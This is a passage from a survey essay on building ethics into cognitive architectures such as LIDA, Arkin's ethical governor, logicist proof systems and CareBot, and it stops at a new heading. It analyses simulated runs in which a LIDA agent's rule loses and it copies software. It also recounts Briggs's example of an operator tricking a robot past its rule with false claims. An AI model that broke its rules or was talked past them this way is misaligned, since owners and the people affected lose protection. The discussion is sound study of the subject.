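| Run | What starts the timer | Timer length | Objection's activation | Cycles the objection needs | Result |
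|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rule | Proposer, 0.60 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 | Timer stops |
| | Proposer, 0.45 | 4 | 0.68 | 3 | Timer stops, and the proposer is now too weak to return |
| Strong temptation | Proposer, 0.90 | 6 | 0.60 | 4 | Timer stops |
| | Proposer, 0.68 | 4 | 0.45 | 5 | Timer runs out, and the agent copies the program |
| Strong rule with an excuse | Proposer, 0.60 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 | Timer stops |
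| | Supporter, 0.50 | 4 | 0.68 | 3 | Timer stops |
| | Proposer, 0.45 | 2 | 0.51 | 4 | Timer runs out, and the agent copies the program |

The strong rule wins the first run because the proposer becomes too weak to continue before the objector does. In the second run, the objection is still strong enough to come to mind, but it would have arrived one cycle too late. Impatience, which shortens the timer, is only part of the cause. If the timer had stayed at six cycles, the second objection would have arrived in time, but it would then have dropped to 0.34, too weak to return. The proposer, at 0.51, would have restarted the timer, and the agent would still have copied the program.

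The third run is the most worrying. The rule is as strong as in the first run, and the excuse is weaker than either the rule or the temptation. The excuse gives no reason to think that copying the program isn't theft. The temptation wins only because the excuse makes the objector object once more and uses up one of the longer timer settings. With these numbers, a rule that began at 1.0 would also fail the third time, since it would need four cycles and have only two.

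Different numbers would change the result. For instance, a designer could set a minimum length for the timer or make codelets lose less activation. But someone has to choose these settings, and in this example they affect the outcome as much as the strength of the rule does.

### What lasts longest

Weakening each codelet after a broadcast can favor desires over duties, even though it applies to proposers, objectors and supporters alike, because their sources of activation differ. In Wallach and colleagues' illustration, the proposer for orange juice responds to a node for thirst, and a thirsty agent will go on sensing its thirst. A rule enters the workspace only when something cues it, so the agent has to recall the duty each time. The strength of this bias would depend heavily on how quickly a weakened codelet recovers, which the design does not specify.

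To win, the objector also has to stop the timer every time, while the proposer needs it to run out only once, because Photoshop is then on the home computer.

The number of codelets on each side also matters, because each codelet weakens individually. James's drunkard has a new excuse for every drink. If each excuse has its own supporter codelet, each supporter starts at full strength, while a single objector has to oppose them all and weakens as it does so. A programmer could strengthen the rule by dividing it among several objectors, one for the law, one for the software's makers and one for the risk of being caught. This might improve the agent's behavior without giving it a better reason to follow the rule.

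James's own account of moral effort runs the other way. He used *P* for the pull of a propensity, *I* for the ideal impulse opposed to it and *E* for effort, and summed up a moral struggle in two lines:

*I* alone < *P*

*I* + *E* > *P*

James held that the ideal (*I*) is weaker than the temptation (*P*) on its own, and wins only if the person makes an effort (*E*). The person makes this effort by keeping a difficult idea in mind until it grows strong enough to stay there easily. A drunkard, for example, makes it by holding on to the thought that drinking is being a drunkard and nothing else. In LIDA, the activations of the proposer and the objector roughly correspond to *P* and *I*, but nothing corresponds to *E*. When the agent attends to its duty, the codelet for that duty gets weaker, whereas James expected attention to strengthen the idea.

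The designers could add something like effort within the existing architecture. They already describe a codelet that reminds the agent of an approaching deadline and gains activation during deliberation. An objector could gain activation in the same way whenever the agent came close to breaking an important rule. But if every objector did this, deliberation would again go on endlessly, so someone would have to decide which duties should get the extra activation, a question that activation itself would no longer settle.

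### Time pressure and moral education

Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that LIDA is morally neutral and may act on strong impulses. They also ask whether proposers and objectors are too simple to represent a real conflict between rules.

They want an agent to consider as much morally relevant information as it can in the time available. They accept that a deadline may force a decision while objections remain, and that the decision may be inadequate. People seldom answer every objection either, even with plenty of time, and a future agent might be able to consider more proposals and objections than a person can. This is a reasonable position for a robot that has a second to decide whether to catch a falling patient, because the patient would fall if it waited for complete agreement.

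It is less persuasive about Photoshop, because nothing forces the employee to decide tonight. The timekeeper cuts deliberation short whether or not there is a deadline, and whatever the stakes. When time runs out, the agent always adopts the proposal. It could instead do nothing, or ask someone, if it had recently met a serious objection. That would be a bad default when the proposal is to help the patient, but a good one when it is to take something.

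In 2011, Wallach and colleagues answered the worry about strong impulses more fully. A rule such as the one against killing can have very high activation because experience has tied it to shame or fear, so other considerations will not easily override it. They concede that this could describe a mere "battle of urges", but argue that the process counts as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons, as they do in the Photoshop example. However, the quality of a reason does not directly affect the result. The thought that most of the work would be for the company is a poor answer to the charge of theft, but it restarts the timer just as a good answer would. The agent can recognise that the answer is poor only if another codelet brings up that objection in time.

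LIDA's designers rely partly on moral education. They did not build LIDA around fixed moral rules, and they compare the experience an agent would need with that needed to teach a young adult to be considerate. The comparison is apt, since a teacher could supply the moral feedback that the agent would not get from an unnoticed theft. If a colleague's disapproval made the agent feel ashamed, its scheme for copying software would lose activation. However, the agent might instead learn to copy software only when no one is likely to find out, and a teacher who saw only how it behaved around others would think the lesson had succeeded.

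Kronsted, Neemeh and colleagues address persistent desires in a later paper on LIDA, *Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents*. They observe that someone who loves cheesesteaks would give in every time he was hungry if he could not form and keep longer-term intentions, such as competing in a triathlon. These intentions include a commitment, which makes them hard to change from one moment to the next. In their revised version of James's theory, an agent's story about itself also provides supporters and objectors. Someone deciding whether to spend money on a concert or save it for a car considers what kind of person she is, as well as what each option would cost.

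This gives a duty support that does not depend on the present moment. An employee who thinks of herself as honest, and is committed to staying honest, has more to set against the urge to copy Photoshop than one remembered rule. But a commitment can also work against the duty. Kronsted and colleagues give the example of an agent whose story about itself is that it gets things done whatever the obstacle. In this case, that commitment would support copying the software despite the licence.

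## Arguments for and against putting ethics inside a general architecture

In LIDA, a rule against stealing competes with the wish for a free copy of Photoshop and can lose. An engineer who finds that unacceptable could instead put the rule in a separate component that checks each action before the agent performs it. Supporters of cognitive architectures can reply that such a component would need many of the abilities the agent already has.

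### A claim about people and a claim about machines

Wallach and colleagues hold that moral decisions use the same mechanisms as other decisions. They describe ethical decision making as choosing an action when constraints, principles, values and social norms play a central role in determining what is acceptable. On that description, moral choices differ from others in what the agent considers, which gives no obvious reason to expect a separate mechanism.

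Pat Langley and Wayne Iba took a similar view in their work with the ICARUS architecture. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, suggests that an agent could store social norms as another kind of goal. His example is a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk, but still takes care not to hit anyone. An agent could weigh the traffic laws against the friend's life much as it weighs a short route against one with fewer stops. Langley presents this as a hypothesis that needs experimental testing, and allows that norms may differ from ordinary goals in ways that require additions to the architecture.

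Psychology offers some support for putting ethics inside a general architecture. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) connects moral judgment with two methods of learning and choice that are not specific to morality. These methods are much like the habitual and outcome-searching systems in Crockett's model.

But this is evidence about people. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, accept that human ethical decisions most likely use the same machinery as other decisions, but still recommend a separate ethical layer for robots. These positions are consistent because a robot's designer can add a component that inspects each action before it happens, which nobody can do for a person. People also use their shared machinery to lie and steal, so its presence in humans is a weak reason to copy it in robots.

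Wallach and colleagues argue that a machine that deals with people socially will need to read emotions and understand language for its ordinary tasks, so it makes sense to use the same abilities for its moral ones. They also think that human cognition is the only available model for moral decision making, apart from hints of it in some animals. They write, however, that general AI need not use human mechanisms, and in 2011 they added that an agent in a narrow domain may need no emotions, theory of mind (an understanding of what others believe and want) or consciousness.

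The argument from economy, that ethical reasoning can reuse the architecture's general mechanisms, would still hold even if psychologists discovered a dedicated moral faculty in the brain. But economy can conflict with safety. Aircraft, for example, carry duplicate instruments because an error in a shared one can mislead everything that depends on it.

### Functional consciousness

Wallach and colleagues (2011) argue that functional consciousness, meaning attention and broadcast, plays a part in most, if not all, moral decisions.

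Their argument starts from a broad definition of a moral choice as one influenced by consideration for its effects on others, such as holding a door for someone. Before an agent in a complex environment can apply a rule to such a choice, it has to recognise that the situation matters morally, separate the essential facts from the rest, judge whether it has enough information, and work out what other people intend. It must do all this in the time available, using information from many sources. LIDA uses attention and broadcast to bring information from many sources to bear on a single choice, so these mechanisms serve moral decisions as they serve decisions in general.

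The argument depends heavily on its broad definition of a moral choice. If nearly all choices are moral choices, a mechanism that handles choices in general will handle most moral ones. The argument also assumes that an agent needs something like a global workspace to combine its information. LIDA can illustrate this assumption but can't confirm it, because its designers made nearly every choice pass through a broadcast. Another program might combine the same information in some other way. Wallach and colleagues accept that agents without consciousness can make moral decisions in many situations by applying rules to the information at hand.

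They add Wallach's evolutionary hypothesis that consciousness and moral decision making developed together. For example, an animal might see a predator too far away to trigger flight, keep watching, and learn that a predator that has just eaten is no threat, so it can go back to feeding its young. This plausibly explains why sustained attention is useful when information is unclear. But the animal's decision is moral only in the loose sense that it involves valuing something. It need not involve concern for effects on others, which their own definition requires.

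The argument does not imply that a LIDA agent would feel anything. The philosopher Steve Torrance defends an "organic view", which holds that only biological organisms can be sentient and that an agent without sentience lacks the empathy moral agency requires. Wallach and colleagues take this view seriously but reply that not every moral challenge calls for empathy. If Torrance is right, they say, silicon agents will never get beyond "a kind of deductive empathy". A robot with that ability might infer from a man's wince that his wrist hurts and offer to carry his bag, without feeling anything for him.

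The argument does raise a real difficulty for anyone who wants to keep ethics separate. An agent has to notice a moral consideration before it can check an action against that consideration. If the robot's only proposal is to deliver lunch, a component that receives only proposed actions gets no information about the man with the sore wrist and will not flag the delivery as wrong.

### A layer that vets actions

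Arkin's ethical governor, the best-known ethics component kept separate from the general architecture, restrains a military robot from using lethal force unlawfully. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a bolt-on component between the system that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

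If P is the set of all the robot's possible responses, some subset of P contains the unethical lethal ones. The governor has to ensure that no response from that subset reaches the hardware. It replaces any such response with an acceptable alternative or with no response at all. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor applies four tests:

1. The robot must have identified the target with sufficient certainty.
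2. No prohibition may apply. One prohibition, for example, covers any identified target close to a cultural landmark.
3. At least one obligation in the mission's rules of engagement must require lethal force.
4. The robot must be able to find a weapon, aim and firing position that keep harm to civilians proportionate to the military need.

The robot fires only if the proposal passes every test, and repeating the proposal makes no difference. LIDA's deliberation has the opposite default, since the agent carries out a proposal once no objections remain. After blocking a proposal, the governor can also notify the operator and request another plan from the planning system.

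Arkin and colleagues built a prototype and ran it in simulation. They believe the design could extend to robots in homes and hospitals, but the laws of war are an unusually convenient starting point because they are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. Arkin and colleagues expect that a healthcare governor would need a logic suited to deeper reasoning about duties.

Vanderelst and Winfield put a similar layer on a humanoid robot but based it on prediction. Their ethical layer simulates each action the robot might take, estimates the results for the robot and for any person nearby, and reduces them to one measure of how desirable the action is. The formula for that measure encodes the designer's ethics, which in the demonstration were Asimov's laws. Two small NAO robots moved around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two possible destinations, one of them dangerous. One robot stood in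 for a human and the other carried the ethical layer. In four experiments, the robot with the ethical layer kept the "human" from harm.

*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) lists five advantages of a separate ethical layer. Engineers could standardise it across robots, use it as a last check before an action, verify it without analysing the rest of the robot, swap in different ethics for different jobs, and use its records to explain a decision or investigate a failure. The ability to swap ethics is also a risk, because an owner could use it to install worse ones.

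They also saw that a layer that could only veto actions would miss any that had not been proposed. Their 2016 design therefore includes a module that generates its own alternatives. In a factory, the module would always consider stopping a person who was walking towards dangerous equipment. If the simulation predicted that opening a door would hit someone, the module could suggest warning them first.

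This deals with the difficulty about noticing, but to make its predictions the layer needs models of the robot's controller, the world and human behaviour. Vanderelst and Winfield call building a general, reliable model of human behaviour a daunting challenge, and hope that models for particular settings will be enough. The more human behaviour the layer has to model, the more it resembles the general architecture it was supposed to supervise, and the harder it becomes to verify.

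### Proof before action

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) would let a robot perform an action only if the robot can prove that the action is permissible. The proof uses a deontic logic that humans have chosen in advance. A deontic logic has symbols for what an agent must do and may do. "Logicist" is the paper's term for AI based on formal logic.

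The method starts with an ethical code, such as a hospital's rules on painkillers. People translate the code into a set of formulas, Φ_C. They add a second set, Ω, for general facts without ethical content, such as that if one moment is later than another and that one is later than a third, the first is later than the third. A third set, Φ_D, covers the particular setting, including the floor plan. In simplified notation, the robot may perform action *a* only if

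Φ_D ∪ Φ_C ∪ Ω ⊢ *a* is permissible

where ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows from the formulas on the left by the logic's rules of inference. The robot must also carry out its obligations, as far as they do not conflict. When the logic can't settle a question, the system consults a human.

Bringsjord and colleagues don't favor any one ethical theory, so a hospital could use utilitarian reasoning for painkiller doses and strict duties for mercy killing. They use logic mainly so that people can trust the robot. Tests show only that a robot behaved well in the cases someone tried, while a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions.

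Ethical reasoning that requires proof could happen inside or outside a general architecture. Arkin's governor also uses logic, in a separate component, and an architecture could in principle run a theorem prover as one of its own processes. Logicists also see a need for quick responses. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) presents a stack of reasoning systems for a robot that runs on DIARC. A fast, shallow layer processes incoming information first. If it classifies the situation as one that calls for ethical reasoning, it passes the problem up to a system that looks for similar past cases, and then, if necessary, to slower and more expressive logics. This is close to the hybrid agent's division between reaction and deliberation, and it has a similar weakness, because the more powerful logics are never used if the shallow layer fails to detect an ethical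 problem.

### Inspection and guarantees

The logicist design is the easiest to inspect, at least in principle. Bringsjord and colleagues want proofs that resemble ordinary human arguments, so that an overseer can follow each step. With an ethical layer, an investigator can read the constraints or see how each simulated action scored. An investigator could also record LIDA's broadcasts and see which objections came up before a decision. But the strength of those objections would depend on thousands of associations that change with experience, so an investigator who inspected them might learn little about how the agent would work three months later.

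This problem comes more from how LIDA stores values than from putting ethics inside the architecture. Langley also wants norms inside the agent, but he wants them to be explicit, and he wants the agent to record which options it considered and why it chose one. He says opaque policies learned from large training sets "will not suffice" for this.

Only the logicists offer a guarantee in the strict sense, and it is conditional. If someone leaves a dangerous drug interaction out of Φ_D, the robot may correctly prove that it is permissible to give a patient the drug. Verification of an ethical layer has a similar limit, since a proof that the layer always blocks actions predicted to cause harm would not show that the predictions are right. Both guarantees are still worth having because they confine the remaining doubt to assumptions that people can list and check. LIDA offers no comparable guarantee,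 since even its strongest constraints can be overridden, though with difficulty.

### Cases nobody foresaw

A general architecture ought to do best at handling new cases. Wallach and colleagues imagine thousands of codelets searching a situation for morally relevant features, and say these can find more and more relevant considerations without anyone specifying them in advance. Yet in the same passage, they say that someone would have to design attention codelets sensitive to moral information. Since LIDA had no working way to create new attention codelets, the claim of open-ended coverage is mostly a hope. In theory, LIDA can combine existing considerations in ways its designers did not plan.

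The governor covers only the situations its designers wrote rules for. On a battlefield, a robot will not fire in a situation that no rule of engagement mentions, which limits the danger. The same caution could be disastrous in a nursing home, where doing nothing may leave a resident lying on the floor. A logicist robot can ask a human what to do, which works when a nurse is nearby and the decision can wait.

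The case for simulation is stronger than the case for either set of written rules. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that simulation can correctly predict outcomes in situations the robot has never met, so nobody has to list every hazard beforehand. However, the robot can consider only the kinds of outcome its designers included in the simulation. For example, a robot that simulates collisions but not embarrassment could safely lead a patient in an open gown down a public corridor.

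### When perception fails

All three approaches are vulnerable to bad information. Briggs shows in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that this can easily defeat even a perfect ethical reasoner. He imagines a robot whose only rule is that it must not knock down a tower of soda cans its operator doesn't own. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. But when the operator positions it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives through the cans, because nobody had equipped it to infer that going straight would knock the tower down.

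Briggs's imaginary programmers fix this, and the operator then tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. After the next fix, he says that the owner has given him the tower. The programmers finally make the robot distrust anyone who gives it a forbidden order, but it then ignores an honest user who forgot which tower was which. Briggs concludes that the robot needs to infer what people believe and intend. It also needs to work out which consequences of its actions matter without considering millions of irrelevant ones, which is a version of the frame problem. General architectures are meant to provide these abilities, so his example supports Wallach and colleagues' argument from economy.

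It does not show that integration solves the problem. If a LIDA agent mistakes the red tower for a green one, that mistake can prompt the action and also keep any objector from raising the rule about the red tower. Separate components may have the same problem. Arkin's governor gets its information about the target from the robot's own perception, supplemented by outside intelligence, and Arkin and colleagues concede that accurate target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Their certainty threshold protects against a robot that is unsure, but not against one that is confidently wrong. Vanderelst and Winfield avoided much of the problem in their experiments by tracking the robots with four overhead cameras and reflective beads on the robots' helmets. An ethical layer would need its own sensors, or at least its own way of interpreting sensor data, to be truly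 independent.

### Kuipers and the role of justification

The designs so far assume that a moral check should influence an action before it happens. *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) outlines an architecture in which explicit reasoning usually comes after the action. It follows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people reach most moral judgments by quick intuition and then reason mainly to justify them. In Haidt's model, people rarely change their judgments through private reasoning and more often change them, though slowly, in response to other people's examples and arguments.

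Kuipers's robot would have fast rules in six areas that Haidt identified, such as care/harm and fairness/cheating. A rule for harm might match a pair of episodes in which a person is content, then distressed by what someone else did. The match produces an immediate emotional evaluation, which can also serve as a reward signal while the robot learns how to act. Over much longer periods, a community deliberates about hard cases, and the results are "compiled", in Kuipers's word, into new fast rules. LIDA can also turn deliberation into habit, but this happens mostly within a single agent.

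He offers this as an outline and lists what building it would require. For instance, the robot would have to recognise from video whether one boy is bullying another, which he considered beyond computer vision in 2016. It would also have to explain its judgments and respond to people's explanations.

On this view, an action also signals what kind of agent performed it. Kuipers considers a self-driving car that meets a child in the road too late to stop, and says that no choice available at that moment is right. Beforehand, though, the car can drive slowly on narrow streets and respond visibly to any sign of pedestrians, so that if an accident does happen, people are more likely to accept that it was unavoidable. A governor that examined only the final swerve would therefore miss the conduct that matters, which is how the car was driving before it met the child.

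Rule checking plays a different role in each design. In Arkin's, a rule decides whether an action may go ahead. In LIDA, a rule serves as an objection, which is one of several influences on the decision. In Kuipers's design, explicit rules mostly help the robot explain an action to other people, who may accept the explanation or challenge it. Through this exchange, the robot and the people can change each other's later intuitions.

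This makes inspection harder, because a good justification may not report what caused the action. Langley rejects such explanations and asks for insight into why the agent acted. Kuipers could answer that people routinely live with them and still correct one another, but that correction relies on people who have different intuitions and are willing to object. Copies of one robot would all miss the same problems, and a community can also adopt a cruel norm.

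Social correction also comes too late for the first person harmed. Haidt's model describes how people judge, and an engineer who accepts it can still add a check that people lack. It would be sensible to add a governor to Kuipers's robot for a few irreversible actions, such as firing a weapon or giving a fatal dose. A governor would help much less with tactless remarks or pushing into a queue, where nobody could write all the rules beforehand and an annoyed bystander can correct the robot.

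## What the LIDA group built

Franklin's group in Memphis had a working program, IDA, before it designed a moral agent.

### IDA

Whenever a sailor's tour of duty ends, the US Navy has to find that sailor a new job. About 280 Navy employees did this full time when Franklin's group took up the problem. Franklin received a large grant from the Navy around 2000, as Graesser, Kugele and Strain recall in *Academic World of Stan Franklin*, and developed a program to do the same work. According to *Current Projects*, a page by Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group, IDA (the Intelligent Distribution Agent) read sailors' emails, deliberated about which jobs were right for each sailor and negotiated with the sailors. It had to consider both the sailor's preferences and the Navy's policies. CMattie, the group's first program based on global workspace theory, had the simpler task of collecting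 details of the coming week's seminars by email and sending out announcements.

Wallach and colleagues describe IDA as implemented and running. They write that in almost every cycle, IDA selected an internal action that built or added to structures in its workspace. Its deliberation therefore consisted mostly of preparing for the contest between proposed jobs. IDA's success is good evidence that the procedure can reach decisions on a realistic problem.

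IDA's performance is not evidence of moral competence, because its programmers had decided in advance which considerations counted. Suppose one sailor asks for Norfolk because her father is dying there, and another asks for San Diego because he likes to surf. IDA could record both as location preferences, but it would treat the first as more important only if a programmer had given it a rule about family illness. Recognising that the first request matters more is a large part of what a moral agent has to do. Wallach and colleagues wrote, when IDA was already running, that no computer system could yet make sophisticated moral decisions.

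### What existed in 2010

The moral design needed much that IDA lacked, including the ability to learn. LIDA's name originally stood for "Learning IDA", and much of the new model had been described but not implemented. In 2014, Franklin, Madl, D'Mello and Snaider gave the conceptual model and the implemented architecture separate labels.

The table below compares the parts the moral design needs. The 2010 column follows Wallach and colleagues' statements. "Running" means at least one program used the part, "designed" means the group had specified it for implementation, and "contemplated" means the group had only an intention or a sketch. The last column draws on later work, mainly the 2016 tutorial, where Franklin and colleagues listed what they had implemented.

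| Part | Status in 2010 | Later status |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual learning | Designed, partly running | Partly running in 2016, with a newer version in a later dissertation |
| Episodic learning | Designed, partly running | Both episodic memories fully running by 2016, but learning in general still partial |
| Procedural learning | Designed, partly running | Partly running in 2016, with a newer version in the same dissertation |
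| Attentional learning | Contemplated | Running in one small agent by 2012 |
| Volitional decisions | Designed for LIDA, after running in IDA | Not running in any LIDA agent in 2016; theory revised in 2021 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | Contemplated | Beyond the software in 2015 |
| Language | Contemplated, and postponed until the rest of LIDA was running | A first paper in 2018, on learning the meaning of vervet monkeys' alarm calls |
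| Theory of mind | Designed in outline | Still a proposal in 2015 |

The group made its clearest progress on attentional learning. In 2012, Faghihi, McCall and Franklin built an agent that had to respond "left" or "right" to a target on a screen. A rectangle on one side of the screen changed colour for a fifth of a second, and then a black target appeared on the same side or the other. The agent took 360 milliseconds on average to respond when the target was on the cued side and 380 when it was not, similar to human participants.

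This agent also created new attention codelets, which LIDA generally had no way to do. When a built-in codelet won the competition for attention, the agent made a new codelet that searched for the most active part of the winning content. The method could help a moral agent learn to notice more, but only from things that had already caught its attention.

Other agents reproduced experiments on the timing of perception and on the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets in a rapid sequence. The attentional blink agent matched human performance with the added assumption that attention draws on a resource that takes about 400 milliseconds to recharge. These agents count as *tested*, but their tasks lasted seconds at most, and none involved a rule or another person's interests.

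The entry for volitional decisions matters most for the moral design. IDA had run a version of the procedure, but six years after the moral design appeared, neither LIDA's general software nor any individual LIDA agent included it. The same was true of emotions, which were supposed to supply the agent's moral intuitions, and of alarms. A LIDA agent therefore could not yet have carried out the internal debate about copying Photoshop.

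### The software framework

Franklin's group wrote a general framework in Java so that it would not have to program every agent from scratch. The framework supplies standard versions of many of LIDA's modules. A researcher describes an agent and its settings in a configuration file and replaces any module that does not suit the task. Codelets run as separate tasks, each with a relative duration, and a scheduler determines when they run, so researchers can simulate experiments in which milliseconds matter. The Cognitive Computing Research Group's *LIDA Software Framework* adds that users should be able to watch the system's inner workings on screen and log important events.

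Wallach and colleagues point out that each agent needs its own senses, actions and motivations, so no single implementation of LIDA can serve every agent. The framework gives a moral agent a working cycle, but the agent's designer still has to add everything specific to morality, including whatever makes another person's distress matter to the agent.

### A simulated care robot

In their 2016 list, Franklin and colleagues marked moral decision making as missing from the framework but partly implemented in an agent. That agent was CareBot, which Tamas Madl and Franklin described in a chapter of Trappl's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015). They modelled it on Care-O-Bot, a real assistive robot that can fetch and carry things with its arm.

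CareBot operates in a simple two-dimensional world containing elderly or disabled patients, a kitchen, a medicine cabinet, a power outlet, and items of food, drink and medication. It fetches things for the patients and alerts a caregiver if it detects that someone has no vital signs. It also has to recharge itself and avoid obstacles. The simulation presents sights and sounds in a form that simple detectors can handle, so CareBot does not have to recognise faces or understand speech.

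In the chapter's main example, CareBot has brought food to patient 2 and is standing next to him when patient 3 calls out. Both facts enter the workspace, along with CareBot's goal of feeding patient 2 and its full battery level. Two coalitions form, one containing patient 2, his closeness and the goal, and the other containing the call and its source. Madl and Franklin write that the first coalition would "presumably" win, and CareBot would then hand over the food. If the call were a medical emergency, a special detector would give the second coalition much more activation, and CareBot would attend to patient 3 instead.

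This is a sensible order of priorities, but a programmer could get the same two results from a single instruction to answer emergencies first and otherwise finish the current task. Madl and Franklin don't report any cases between the two, such as a call that might be an emergency or a third patient who has been waiting quietly for an hour, which would better show what an architecture adds.

They also report no measurements. They do not say how many times they ran the simulation, how often CareBot chose correctly or how long a patient waited, and even the outcome of the main example is a prediction. They mention the moral Turing test, in which an observer compares a machine's behaviour with people's without knowing which is which. The machine passes if the observer does not judge it less moral than people on average. They did not give CareBot this test or compare it with human judgment in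 any other way.

### Constraints at four levels

Madl and Franklin chose simple constraints because they thought a full ethical framework would be very difficult to implement with the technology of the time, even if everyone agreed on one. Robots that could harm people were already coming into use, so a short-term solution was necessary. Madl and Franklin also argued that the problem grows with the number of things a robot can do, so a robot that only fetches and carries needs far fewer rules.

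They describe constraints at four levels. CareBot uses the first two.

- **The body.** CareBot moves at limited speed and may carry only light objects.
- **Quick reactions.** Its designers chose the things it can perceive and the actions it can select to suit its narrow job.
- **Deliberation.** An agent could recall explicit rules from declarative memory and simulate the consequences of its actions. Madl and Franklin had not implemented this.
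- **Metacognition.** An agent could examine its own rules, for instance by applying Kant's categorical imperative to them. The LIDA software did not support this, and they considered it intractable with the available computing power and cognitive models.

Physical limits are the most dependable of these, because a slow, weak robot cannot hit anyone hard whatever it decides, but they don't prevent harm that requires no force. For example, Madl and Franklin imagine that patient 2 is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert. A designer could add a "concern" node that becomes active when sugary food is present, and an action for calling a caregiver or doctor. The caregiver might then explain the danger or suggest something else to eat. The version of CareBot that ran lacked these additions, so it would presumably have delivered the dessert.

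If no human answered, the robot would face a moral conflict between respecting the patient's wishes and protecting his health, perhaps by asking him to wait. Madl and Franklin say that the robot could use volitional decision-making here, but LIDA did not yet have it. The part of the workspace where the robot would imagine each outcome was not developed well enough either.

They also describe a more ambitious, utilitarian agent. It would use LIDA's proposed theory of mind to estimate and represent the good feelings of everyone an action affects, then compare the totals. To keep the calculation manageable, designers would have to limit its time and the number of people it includes. When a dilemma exceeded those limits, the agent would fall back on its quick reactions. This is uncomfortable because the agent would stop calculating in the cases where its choice affected the most people.

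### Adding ethics one test at a time

Madl and Franklin propose starting with a few constraints instead of a complete theory, then testing the robot and adding more constraints when it goes wrong. They take this idea from Thomas Powers, who calls it incremental machine ethics, and combine it with a software engineering method. Programmers write tests that define acceptable and unacceptable results before they add an ability, and they run all the tests again after every change.

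Suppose one test simulates a patient falling. The robot passes if it calls for help immediately, checks for injuries and vital signs, and summons an ambulance if necessary. A programmer later teaches the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot now goes to the power outlet while the patient is on the floor, it fails the old test, and the programmer knows that the new behaviour needs a limit. Madl and Franklin suggest legal cases and UNESCO's casebooks on bioethics as sources for such tests.

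The idea suits LIDA well because a LIDA agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Madl and Franklin propose running the tests while the robot is in service and switching it off if it fails one. That would be a poor safeguard for a patient who relied on the robot to call an ambulance, unless someone else could take over. Still, this is the most practical proposal in the chapter, and a designer could use it with any architecture. Madl and Franklin describe the method but report no set of tests that CareBot passed.

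### How much of the moral design ran

CareBot used the ordinary LIDA cycle, which the 2010 design requires. But that design was meant to answer six groups of questions, and CareBot bears on only part of the first, which concerns where an agent's values are and how it learns them. Its designers put its priorities in its goals and detectors, and Madl and Franklin do not report that it learned any new ones. CareBot did not address the remaining questions, which concern rules, the start and end of deliberation, imagination, and learning from the moral outcome of an action.

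CareBot was not a hybrid agent, because it had reactions set by hand by its designers but no explicit rules. So the interaction between reactions and rules, which is the disputed part of the hybrid proposal, never ran.

CareBot never had a physical body. In 2015, LIDA could control only software agents, though work was under way to connect it to the PR2, a research robot with two arms. By 2016, the group had partially connected an individual agent to a robot.

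### After 2015

CareBot seems to have been the group's last work on moral agents. The Cognitive Computing Research Group's *Papers*, a list that runs to 2023, includes four publications on the subject from 2008 to 2015 and no later titles on it. From 2016, the group wrote about spatial memory, motivation, the self and how an agent represents its own body. It had also planned a medical program called MAX, which would have read patients' records and worked out possible diagnoses over many cycles. MAX might have brought deliberation back into LIDA, but the list has no paper with MAX in its title after 2014.

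Some of the later work could still serve a moral agent. Kugele, one of Franklin's doctoral students, built a new version of LIDA for his dissertation, with mental imagery and reasoning by simulation. CareBot would have needed abilities like these to imagine what the dessert would do to a diabetic patient. Two 2023 papers by Dong concern agents that describe their own conscious contents. If accurate, these descriptions could make a robot easier to inspect.

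Franklin retired in December 2013, at 81, according to the University of Memphis, but he continued his research. Steve Strain, a former student, recalls in Graesser and colleagues' collection that the group's weekly meetings became less frequent after Franklin retired and ended in early 2019. Franklin still met Strain individually every week until September 2022, when he became too ill. He died on January 23, 2023, aged 91, as the University of Memphis reported in *Researcher and AI Pioneer Passes Away*. By then Kugele and Strain, who had both worked closely with him, were teaching, Kugele at Rhodes College and Strain in the University of Memphis's biomedical engineering department. The latest announcement on the Cognitive Computing Research Group's home page dates from June 2021.

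Work on the software continued after Franklin's death. A Python rewrite of the framework is published as a package called lidapy, whose release 0.3.3 was prepared with Python 3.13, which came out in October 2024. The package carries the University of Memphis' *LIDA Framework Software Non-Exclusive, Non-Commercial Use License*, which lets researchers use and modify the framework without charge. Its terms still include a request that they send a copy of anything they publish to Dr. Stan Franklin.

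## Moral choices programmed in Soar, ACT-R and other architectures

Researchers have written and run several programs that make a moral choice within a cognitive architecture. CareBot is one, and others use ICARUS, Soar, ARCADIA, Cogent and ACT-R. These programs all count as *built*. Their makers checked whether each one worked as intended, but did not compare its choices with people's.

How much of each choice came from the architecture, and how much from the programmer? *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) notes that all Soar agents use the same architecture. If one agent behaves more ethically than another, the difference must come from knowledge that someone added or that the agent learned.

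Iba and Langley implemented their view of moral cognition in ICARUS, and the work led them to suggest that morality is a special case of everyday cognition. According to the review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), ICARUS matches what it perceives to stored concepts and uses its goals to select skills, which are made up of smaller skills or actions. To program a moral choice, someone might define a concept for a wallet that belongs to another person and a goal of returning such wallets. ICARUS could then look for the owner much as it would look for a petrol station.

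A program can support only part of Iba and Langley's suggestion. If ICARUS makes a moral choice with its ordinary concepts, goals and skills, those mechanisms are enough for that choice, but people might still use different ones. The moral choice in the wallet example depends mostly on the concept of ownership, which the programmer supplied.

### A robot that can refuse food

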